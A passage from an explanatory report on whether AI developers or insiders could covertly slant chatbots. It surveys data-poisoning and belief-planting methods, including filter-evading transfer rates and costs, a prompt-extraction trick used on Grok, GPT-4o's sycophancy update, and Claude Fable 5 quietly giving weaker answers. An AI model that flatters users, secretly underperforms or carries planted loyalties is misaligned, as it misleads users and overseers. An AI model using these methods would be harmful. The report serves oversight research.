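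The theorem covers only one small training step, whereas real training involves thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem guarantees nothing once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the student's steps keep pointing towards the trait over longer training, though only in a small image-recognition task. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the cat experiment, because the teacher there got its trait from an instruction, not from a training step.

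In practice the effect is fragile. It nearly vanishes when the teacher and student models come from different families, such as when researchers trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data also destroys it.

The fine-tuning method also matters. Most of the experiments on open models use LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect faded when the addition was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect from full fine-tuning in three models.

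The result also depends on the system prompt. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student model named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, this rose to 50% with the system prompt used in training, but only to 13% with no system prompt. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. A developer who wanted to favour the politician would have easier methods.

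### Transfer that survives filtering

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, got around several of these limits by using ordinary requests instead of numbers. A teacher model with a hidden bias towards a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to everyday prompts, and the researchers removed every answer that visibly referred to the target. Student models from other families still picked up the bias. GPT-4.1, trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3, named Reagan in 80% of replies to questions about its favourites, even after the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. Models trained on clean answers almost never named him.

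A filtering model given an exact description of the method flagged no more than 6% of the poisoned answers. After another model rewrote every answer, GPT-4.1 trained on the rewritten answers still named Reagan 60% of the time. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from such defences as marginal, but in their own results, rewriting cut the rate for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24%.

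These results show that a commercial model can acquire a preference from text in which other models detect almost nothing suspicious. They don't show that a tiny amount of such text is enough. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, and success depended on the percentage of poisoned answers rather than their number, so 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Mixing a few thousand into a much larger fine-tuning set might therefore achieve very little. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for triggers, where the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than the percentage.

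The tests were also blunt. A chatbot that calls Reagan its favourite president has an obvious bias, but we can't tell from that how it would summarise an argument about taxes.

### Planting beliefs with synthetic documents

Someone can make a model treat a false claim as true by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents that take the claim for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model much larger than those in the pretraining experiments. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, using documents such as articles and textbook passages. They say a model believes a claim if it uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

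One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The fine-tuned model used the wrong figure when it wrote software for an oven. It also kept affirming most of the claims when told that its recent training had included something false, and when a second model argued with it over several turns. Instructing a model in its system prompt to accept the same claims had a much weaker effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), which used 10,000 documents per claim, also found that beliefs from training withstood argument better than beliefs from a prompt.

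Slocum and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents, but the beliefs began to appear with 2,000 to 10,000, or about one to five million tokens. Generating the full 40,000 cost around $80 per claim. The documents needed to vary, because paraphrases of a single text taught the model to repeat the claim but not to apply it widely.

How well the method worked depended on how plausible the claim was. It worked well for recent events the model knew little about, but less well for the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which the model could identify as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that models trained on false statements switched answers abruptly, in one case after only about 100,000 tokens of entirely poisoned text.

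Someone who wanted to help our politician could therefore plant a plausible falsehood, such as a claim that her tax cut created a certain number of jobs. Slocum and colleagues found that their models sometimes brought up a planted claim when answering loosely related questions, which might reveal the planting. Mixing in ordinary web text and marking the synthetic documents with a special tag made this much rarer but didn't stop it entirely.

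It is less clear whether the method can instil a general attitude, because Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites several groups that have mixed synthetic documents into earlier stages of training to instil values, and Anthropic's work on blackmail shows that such documents can change a model's behaviour.

Even a large amount of training data can fail to change a model's behaviour as intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score, as compatible with good behaviour. The training was meant to stop a model that learned to cheat on tests from misbehaving in other ways, but it did not. The documents contained about 200 million tokens, far more than Slocum and colleagues needed to plant a fact.

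### Narrow data with broad side effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can change how it behaves on others. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure computer code made it behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. In later work on what they call weird generalisation, they trained models on outdated names for birds, and the models began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. Another of their datasets, about Israeli dishes, produced a pro-Israel slant. This example is the most relevant here because someone could create a political slant with data that contains no politics.

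Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built a system that automatically searches for training datasets with unexpected side effects. It found 6,575 of them for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. Each dataset had only about 150 examples, and many also produced the behaviour in models other than the small one used in the search. The researchers asked machine-learning specialists to predict a side effect for a sample of the datasets. The specialists were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same sample.

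The total needs some caution because a dataset qualified if it raised the behaviour clearly above its normal rate, so some of the effects may be small. The total also depends on other language models, which judged whether the behaviour was present and whether the data looked natural. Even so, 150 ordinary-looking examples are far fewer than the 3,000 conversations, and they would be even less likely to appear in a summary of training data.

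Developers can cause these effects by accident. Ye and colleagues report that training data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made the deployed model less honest, and that Anthropic used this finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8. Because this happened in a real product, it is strong evidence that a narrow dataset can broadly change a frontier model's behaviour. It also shows that an odd slant in a chatbot's answers is poor evidence that its developer intended it.

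*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on one task could make what it later learned under one prompt carry over more to other prompts. The same small dataset may therefore have a narrow effect on one model and a broad effect on another, depending on their earlier training.

### What nobody has demonstrated

None of these experiments shows that a small insertion can give a frontier-scale model a slant that affects its answers to many kinds of question about the politician, survives the rest of training and is faint enough for users to miss. The gibberish was neither broad nor subtle. The preference for Boeing was fairly subtle, but mostly faded in models much smaller than a commercial chatbot. GPT-4.1 did acquire the fondness for Reagan, but only from a dataset with a high proportion of poisoned answers.

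*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) summarises an older fine-tuning experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the share of negative responses from 0% to 40%. However, openly negative answers are easier to notice than a slight difference in warmth.

Broad political leanings may depend more on the corpus as a whole. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the political stances in training data with models' answers on policy issues and found an average correlation of 0.88. OLMo 3, a model with public training data, already leaned the same way after pretraining as it did when finished. The correlation doesn't prove that the data caused the answers, but if the data did, someone who wanted a broad slant might have to change much of the corpus, and filtering might not be enough, since common filters had only a limited effect on political content.

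The 3,000 conversations fall between these cases. They contain 1.5 million tokens, which is enough to plant a plausible fact, and they are directly about the politician. If the developer fine-tuned the finished chatbot on them alone, its behaviour would very likely change. If the developer mixed them with a million other conversations, they would make up 0.3% of the set, and the evidence doesn't settle what would happen. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of examples would matter most, but Draganov and colleagues' results suggest that the percentage would.

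### Insiders and outsiders

An outsider who wants to influence a model through the web has to get text into the corpus first. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances for comments posted on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. About 72% of test comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

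$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which automated tools could do. The researchers simulated the comments and used one public set of filters, so the odds at a commercial developer could be quite different. But the DeepSeek case shows that an outsider can succeed with a narrow trigger.

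| | Outsider posting on the web | Insider with access to training |
|---|---|---|
| **Getting the data in** | Unlikely for any one page | Near certain if nobody checks |
| **Stage of training** | Usually pretraining, with all post-training still to come | Any stage, including the last |
| **Share of the dataset** | Tiny | Potentially large, in a small fine-tuning set |
| **Checking the result** | After the model's release | Before release, with time to try again |
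| **Evidence left behind** | Public web pages | Internal files and logs, if the company keeps them |

An insider's greatest advantage is probably being able to choose the stage of training at which to add data. Most of the preference that Graf and colleagues planted disappeared in post-training, but an insider can add data after post-training has finished. The insider can also make the data a large share of a small final dataset, the condition that favoured the attack by Draganov and colleagues. Someone with access to the weights can even train a belief into an earlier version of a model and transfer the resulting change to the finished one, a technique that *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* investigates.

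An insider can also measure the slant before release and adjust the data until it is as faint or as strong as they want, whereas an outsider gets one attempt per model and may wait months to learn whether it worked. The published experiments probably understate what a determined employee could do, because few of them involve repeated attempts to produce a particular slant in one model. Each attempt would require computing time and another training run, though, so a company that logged both would have a record of the attempts.

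## Developer changes to chatbots that became public

An insider can change a chatbot's answers without retraining it, by editing its instructions. According to xAI, someone at the company rewrote the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without approval at least twice in 2025. Strange answers alone don't prove that anyone changed a chatbot, so the strongest cases are those in which a company statement, a published prompt or first-hand reporting documents the change.

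### Grok in 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is available in its own app and on the social network X. Elon Musk owns both xAI and X. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, its answers included claims that Musk was the biggest spreader of misinformation on X and that Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI confirmed the death-penalty answers and added a line to the system prompt to stop them, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

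Users then discovered a second instruction, which xAI had not announced. eWeek reports that someone asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print all the instructions it was following. The list included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said the episode showed the benefit of keeping prompts open. But The Decoder noted that the same prompt told Grok never to display the prompt, so the user found the line only because Grok failed to comply. Outsiders had no way to check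 who had asked for the change.

In April, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named either man and instead answered that the biggest spreader was hard to identify. Rephrasing the question made no difference. The Decoder took this as a sign of deliberate modification. That is plausible, since the new answers had much the same effect as the February instruction, but no published prompt or company statement establishes the cause.

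The next documented change was much easier to notice. On 14 May, Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to posts on unrelated subjects. Two days later, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt early on 14 May (The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, the modification instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process.

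xAI reversed the change, promised closer monitoring and stricter controls on employees, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It did not disclose who had made the change, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* points out. Grok did give users a supposed copy of the instruction, but language models can invent such things. At the time, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major developers with public system prompts (TechYes).

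Because xAI had published Grok's prompt, the July changes were easier for outsiders to follow. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI updated the public prompt to tell Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*) and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). When the New York Times repeated the question about violence, Grok's answer attributed more incidents to the left.

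The Times also asked Grok 41 political questions under its successive published prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on the economy and government. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025). A few lines in a prompt can evidently shift the political slant of a chatbot's answers within days, though not always in the intended direction.

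Unlike the February instruction, these were publicly disclosed, but someone who asked Grok about political violence would have had to look on GitHub to learn that the instructions had changed. Musk sometimes announced his intentions. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he wrote that he would "fix that by morning", and its answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his concerns (WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

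On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologised and blamed a different change. It said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds into the X version of Grok had accidentally restored old instructions. These stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the bot (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* reports that xAI said the cause was unrelated to the underlying language model. The company deleted the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new prompt.

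Czopek thought the politically incorrect instruction and Grok's training had probably both contributed. The timing fits xAI's account better, since the bad posts appeared hours after the code update and days after the prompt change. But the two sets of instructions may have produced the posts together, and xAI later removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3. Only xAI has the records that could settle this. If its account is right, the published prompt did not include all the instructions Grok received that day.

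Users saw Grok 4, which xAI released that month, search for Musk's opinions before it answered controversial questions, but not before it answered an uncontroversial one about the best type of mango. Its system prompt contained no instruction to do this, and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides (The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*).

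xAI's explanation was that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was built by xAI, and went looking for what xAI or Musk had said. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, had already suggested something similar. He also found the fix, a new line in the public prompt telling Grok that its answers must come from its own "independent analysis". Nobody has shown that xAI intended the behaviour. A line in a prompt leaves the weights alone, however, so the tendency may well have remained in the model.

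### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's best-known mistake of this kind happened in training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of why an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

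A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though nobody wrote an instruction to flatter or chose any flattering examples.

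OpenAI tested the update before release, but none of the checks that decide whether a model can launch tested for flattery. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, as one would expect if it was flattering them. A few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

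By Sunday 27 April, problems seen in early use had led OpenAI to add a temporary correction to the system prompt. It began restoring the previous version of the model the next day and finished about 24 hours later. It also promised to test for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes said too little about the changes. A small number of staff had therefore changed how ChatGPT spoke to a great many people without telling them, though nobody intended the result. The company's own Model Spec discourages flattery, so its readers would have expected the opposite of what happened. This change in tone was crude, and a reward signal that made the model slightly warmer towards one politician would probably not have prompted a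 rollback in four days.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic planned a restriction for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. When the system detected a request for help developing frontier language models, it would give a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

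Anthropic disclosed the policy in the model's 319-page system card, but not in individual conversations. The original text, preserved by Willison (2026), lists three possible methods: altering the prompt, applying steering vectors, and fine-tuning a small number of parameters. Camargo described steering during generation as something a company could do in secret. Steering vectors are one such technique, though Anthropic listed them as a way to make its own model's answers less useful, not to promote an opinion.

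The launch announcement listed three areas in which Anthropic restricted the model, and said that users would be told whenever a restriction applied. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* complains that the fourth, hidden restriction appeared only in the system card. The post also considers the best argument for secrecy, that a visible refusal helps attackers by showing them when an attempt has failed. But secrecy also prevents honest users from reporting mistakes, and lets the company gradually extend the restriction without anyone outside noticing.

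Researchers and developers objected within hours. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, sending affected requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifying the user. It warned that there might be more false alarms. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now notes that an earlier version described the original safeguards.

Without the system card, testers could easily have missed the restriction. If it affected 0.03% of requests at random, someone who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would have about a 26% chance of triggering it, and would then have to recognise that a reasonable-looking answer was worse than it should have been. Someone working on language models would trigger it far more often, but would find it just as hard to recognise. Goldman also reports that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, earlier in 2026, and that developers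 complained about worse performance, not about slanted answers.

The clearest report of a change to training data concerns sexual content. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, says that in spring 2025 xAI gave the employees who prepared its training data a waiver in which it asked them to agree to work with profane and sexual material. Enikos' *Grok*, a longer Greek version of the report, says the team then encountered recordings of sexual conversations with Grok, including some from Tesla cars, while training it to have such conversations. Musk was pressing staff to increase the time people spent talking to the chatbot.

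xAI released its sexualised companions openly, so users could see the result. What they couldn't see was how the company had trained them or why, and those details emerged because former employees talked and reporters obtained documents. The case is good evidence that a company's leaders can redirect training for commercial reasons. It isn't evidence of political retraining, and no public report appears to document any at xAI in 2026. In August, Musk told SpaceX staff that xAI would train Grok on internal company data, including their work (Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*), but the effect on its answers is unknown.

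In one unexplained episode, Grok told users that Musk was a better role model than Jesus and a better pitcher than the baseball star Randy Johnson. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* reported that xAI had "seemingly" reprogrammed Grok. That suspicion is reasonable, but no such change has been documented.

### How the changes came to light

| Case | What changed | How people found out | Did anyone intend the effect? |
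|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | A user extracted the prompt | Yes; xAI blames one employee |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Odd answers to unrelated posts | Apparently; xAI has not named the person |
| Grok, early July 2025 | System prompt | xAI published the prompt | Yes, a more "politically incorrect" Grok |
| Grok on X, 7–8 July 2025 | Code that supplied old instructions | Antisemitic posts | No, according to xAI |
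| Grok 4, July 2025 | No specific change known | Users saw its searches | No, according to xAI |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Reward signals | Flattering answers, then OpenAI's account | No |
| Grok's sexual content, 2025 | Training data | Former employees and leaked documents | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hidden limits on some answers | Anthropic's system card | Yes |

People inside a developer have changed a chatbot's answers without telling its users, and in February 2025 one employee may have done so alone. Both of the unauthorised Grok changes got past a review process that should have stopped them. This supports the proposal to require a second person's approval for such changes, provided that nobody can bypass the requirement.

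Users noticed most of these problems within hours or days, without any legal right to inspect the company, and supporters of competition and outside testing can cite this in their favour. But users could not fully investigate the problems themselves. They could see that GPT-4o's responses had become flattering, but they learned about the thumbs-up signal only because OpenAI chose to explain it. The public still has only xAI's account of who was responsible for the two unauthorised prompt changes, which an inspector with access to the edit history could have checked.

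The known cases are also a biased sample, because users can sometimes extract a system prompt with a well-chosen question but have no comparable way to extract the examples that shaped a model's weights. Suppose developers made 20 undisclosed changes to prompts and 20 to training, and ten of the prompt changes became public but only one of the training changes did. The public might wrongly conclude that developers rarely interfere with training. The real proportions are unknown. Training material does occasionally leak, as Anthropic's document about Claude's values did, but in that case Claude had learned the text closely enough to reproduce it.

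Some secret prompts are more likely to leak than others. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) gave eight frontier models instructions and told them not to mention the instructions. Some models tried to comply but mentioned the instruction in their written reasoning more often when it was harmful than when it was benign. If the same is true of commercial chatbots, an instruction to suppress criticism of a politician would be easier to discover than one to mildly favor a brand.

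Clumsy changes are also easier to find. The May instruction was noticed because Grok mentioned South Africa to people who had asked about something else. If it had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer. Grok also posts many of its answers publicly on X, where a large audience is looking for signs of Musk's influence, so the number of Grok cases is a poor measure of how xAI compares with other developers.

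As of late 2026, no secret loyalty in a deployed model had been publicly confirmed, in these cases or any other. The instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump comes closest, because someone added it deliberately, it protected particular people, and xAI had not told users about it. But it was one line in a prompt, and its effect should have ended when xAI deleted it. Grok 4's searches for Musk's views came from the model itself, but xAI says nobody intended them. A developer who competently trained a secret loyalty into a model would avoid the extractable prompts and bizarre answers that exposed most of these changes, so the absence of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists.

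## What outside tests of political answers can show

People discovered most of the changes to Grok and ChatGPT by noticing odd answers. Researchers can also test systematically for a slant. These tests are good at showing whether a slant exists, but much worse at showing which part of the system produced it or whether anyone intended it.

### The Convovo study

In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor. The researchers used the API, not the consumer apps, and added the instruction "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

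The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races, which mostly follows from the first two figures. If every answer named a Democrat or a Republican, the models could agree on a Republican in at most 3% of races and on a Democrat in at most 8%, for a maximum of 11%.

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models were not simply naming the likely winner. The details of a race still affected Grok's answer, since it chose the Republican in 65% of those heavily Democratic districts, compared with 92% overall. Parikh noticed that Grok was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as sexual harassment claims.

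Both models searched the web, but they cited different sources. Grok often cited nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, but it also cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23% and X in 41%. GPT relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content deals with the last three. GPT searched more for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT also sometimes looked up the Democrat but not the Republican.

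The citations do not establish that the sources caused the recommendations, because several processes could produce the same list. The models write their own search queries, so a model that already favoured Democrats might search for reasons to vote for them. Parikh suspects that both models did something like this. The search engine might also rank partisan pages highly, or the company might instruct the model which sites to use.

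TechCrunch, which reported the study, asked Parikh to run a sample of 30 races with search turned off. Given the candidates' names, GPT chose the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok chose the Democrat in three races and declined to choose in the other 27.

GPT chose the Democrat in 96% of the races in which it made a choice, almost the same as before, so its preference didn't depend on what it found online. Parikh concluded that the preference is "in the weights". That is the most likely explanation, but OpenAI could also have added an instruction or steered the output as the model wrote it, and Camargo's proof shows that no one can rule out either from the answers alone.

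Even if the preference is in the weights, it could have come from web pages in the corpus, the tastes of the people who ranked answers, or examples someone wrote to favour Democrats. It could plausibly be unintended, since the open model OLMo 3 already had its political lean at the end of pretraining.

Parikh thinks that Grok's search terms and sources determined its choices. The test partly supports him, because Grok's Republican lean disappeared without search. It doesn't show that Grok is neutral without search, because a model that refuses to choose may still have a preference, and three answers are too few to measure one. Parikh also changed two things at once by removing the search results and adding a list of candidates.

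Every request through Grok's API also carried about 1,240 tokens of text, or roughly 900 English words, that the researchers had not written and could neither read nor remove. Parikh called the tokens potentially "hidden instructions", which is a reasonable suspicion after the 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump. But the text could just as well contain safety rules, the date and a description of the search tool. If it did describe the search tool, turning search off may have removed that description too, so the 30-race test can't separate the effect of the sources from the effect of instructions about how to use them. SpaceXAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the text, and anyone could then check whether it came to about 1,240 tokens.

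| Possible cause | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A preference in the weights | Likely, since it persisted without search | None visible without search, but refusals could hide one |
| Search queries and sources | Not needed to produce the preference | Apparently needed for the Republican choices |
| Instructions the company added | Not ruled out | About 1,240 unseen tokens, contents unknown |
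| Somebody's intention | Unknown | Unknown |

### Forced choices and ordinary use

OpenAI replied that the study doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, because the app declines to tell users how to vote. In Convovo's initial test, the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok both declined. OpenAI's reply is a fair objection to the claim that ChatGPT recommends Democrats 97% of the time.

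However, Parikh later used simple prompts to get recommendations from both apps, and these largely matched his earlier results. This suggests that the apps have a rule against recommending candidates but may still have the underlying preference. If so, that preference could affect answers the rule doesn't cover, such as which issues matter most in an election.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. On immigration, it listed several of the Republican senator's positions and noted that her opponent had published less detail. A slant in such a conversation would lie in what the chatbot looked up and what it left out, which a count of recommendations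 doesn't measure.

Anthropic raised a similar objection to a different study. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, tested seven chatbots that October and found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about a third of its answers to questions about voting. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers did part of the work through the API. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), the nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API answers with those from the website and found them comparable. The study measured factual errors, not political slant, but a systematic comparison of API and website answers would address much of OpenAI's objection.

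Forced choices can also make a weak preference look strong. Suppose a model gives the Democrat a 55% probability and the Republican 45% in every race. If the software always takes the likelier answer, it will return the Democrat every time, but if it picks at random according to those probabilities, it will return the Democrat in about 55% of races. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a study of Grok 4 and several rivals by the software-testing company Promptfoo, set this randomness to zero and told the models to take a definite stance. A test with those settings can show that a preference is consistent, but not how strong it is.

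Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, objects to tests with fixed answer choices in general. He argues that people rarely ask a chatbot to pick from a list of political positions, and that bias in ordinary use is likely to be subtler.

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measured how much a test's format affects its results. It tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes, meaning support for punishment by the authorities, for obedience to them and for strict social convention. The models responded to statements from 15 psychological questionnaires, chose what to do in 120 invented situations, and answered 1,000 realistic requests, such as one for a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics. All the models often agreed with authoritarian statements in the questionnaires, but they expressed such views much less often when answering the realistic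 requests.

This could mean that the questionnaires exaggerate the problem, or that developers have trained their models to behave well in realistic tasks. A comparison of Olmo 3 versions from different stages of training gave little support to the second explanation. Even before post-training, Olmo 3 was about as unlikely to express authoritarian views in realistic tasks as other models that had finished training.

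A simple system prompt made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian views. An outside tester who finds such views in a company's chatbot therefore can't assume they came from the developer of the underlying model, because the company could have written a prompt that produced them.

### Slants that follow a model's country

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures rather than to give opinions. They used whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

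The researchers converted the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1. If a model described our politician positively and her rival neutrally, their scores would be 0.75 and 0.5. The researchers also tagged each person by the causes he or she supported or opposed, such as the European Union, and averaged each model's ratings for each of the 61 tags. One gap between two people would mean little, but a similar gap across dozens of people with the same tag would be hard to explain by chance.

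Western models were more favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The contrast was sharpest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American group rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists higher, while the Chinese group rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher.

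Part of this difference comes from language, since the same model gave different assessments in different languages. But models from different regions also differed in ways that language didn't fully explain, so Buyl and colleagues infer that developers' choices matter too. They did not try to identify which choices, because the companies disclose too little. The study can't distinguish a political decision from, say, a carelessly designed filter on the training data, although the paper's title could suggest that developers deliberately pass on their views.

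The American results fit less well with the claim that models reflect their creators' ideologies. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures and Grok to figures associated with national sovereignty, much as the companies' reputations would suggest. However, the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok more than Gemini. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, nevertheless said that models' viewpoints align "fairly strikingly" with the perceived views of their makers.

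Einwiller and colleagues found no such pattern for authoritarianism. When models responded to the questionnaire statements in free text, about 52% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses favored the authoritarian side, compared with about 17% for China's DeepSeek V3.2, although the margins of error were wide. Language may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Einwiller and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, and a developer's influence could appear mainly in the language of its home market.

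Researchers can trace refusals more easily when a model's weights are public. Tech Trenches' *The Bias Lives in the Weights* describes *R1dacted*, a 2025 paper that identified questions DeepSeek R1 refuses but other models answer. R1 still refuses questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan's status when people run it on their own computers without DeepSeek's filters or system prompt, so the refusals must come largely from the weights. A test of DeepSeek's own app couldn't have established this, and nobody outside the companies can run Grok 4.7 or GPT-6.1 Sol on their own computers.

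Perplexity, an American search company, trained a version of R1 to remove the censorship. The retrained model passed the usual benchmarks, but according to Tech Trenches, it began refusing to answer again under hostile questioning.

The weights don't show why R1 refuses these questions. The best evidence of the developer's intent comes from Chinese law rather than from the tests. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold core socialist values, which gives a Chinese developer an obvious reason to train such refusals.

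In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also evaluated what DeepSeek's models say when they do answer. It reported that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The evaluators worked for a government that regards China as a rival, and testing for misleading American narratives might have produced a different ranking. The comparison is still good evidence that the models differ on the subjects it covered.

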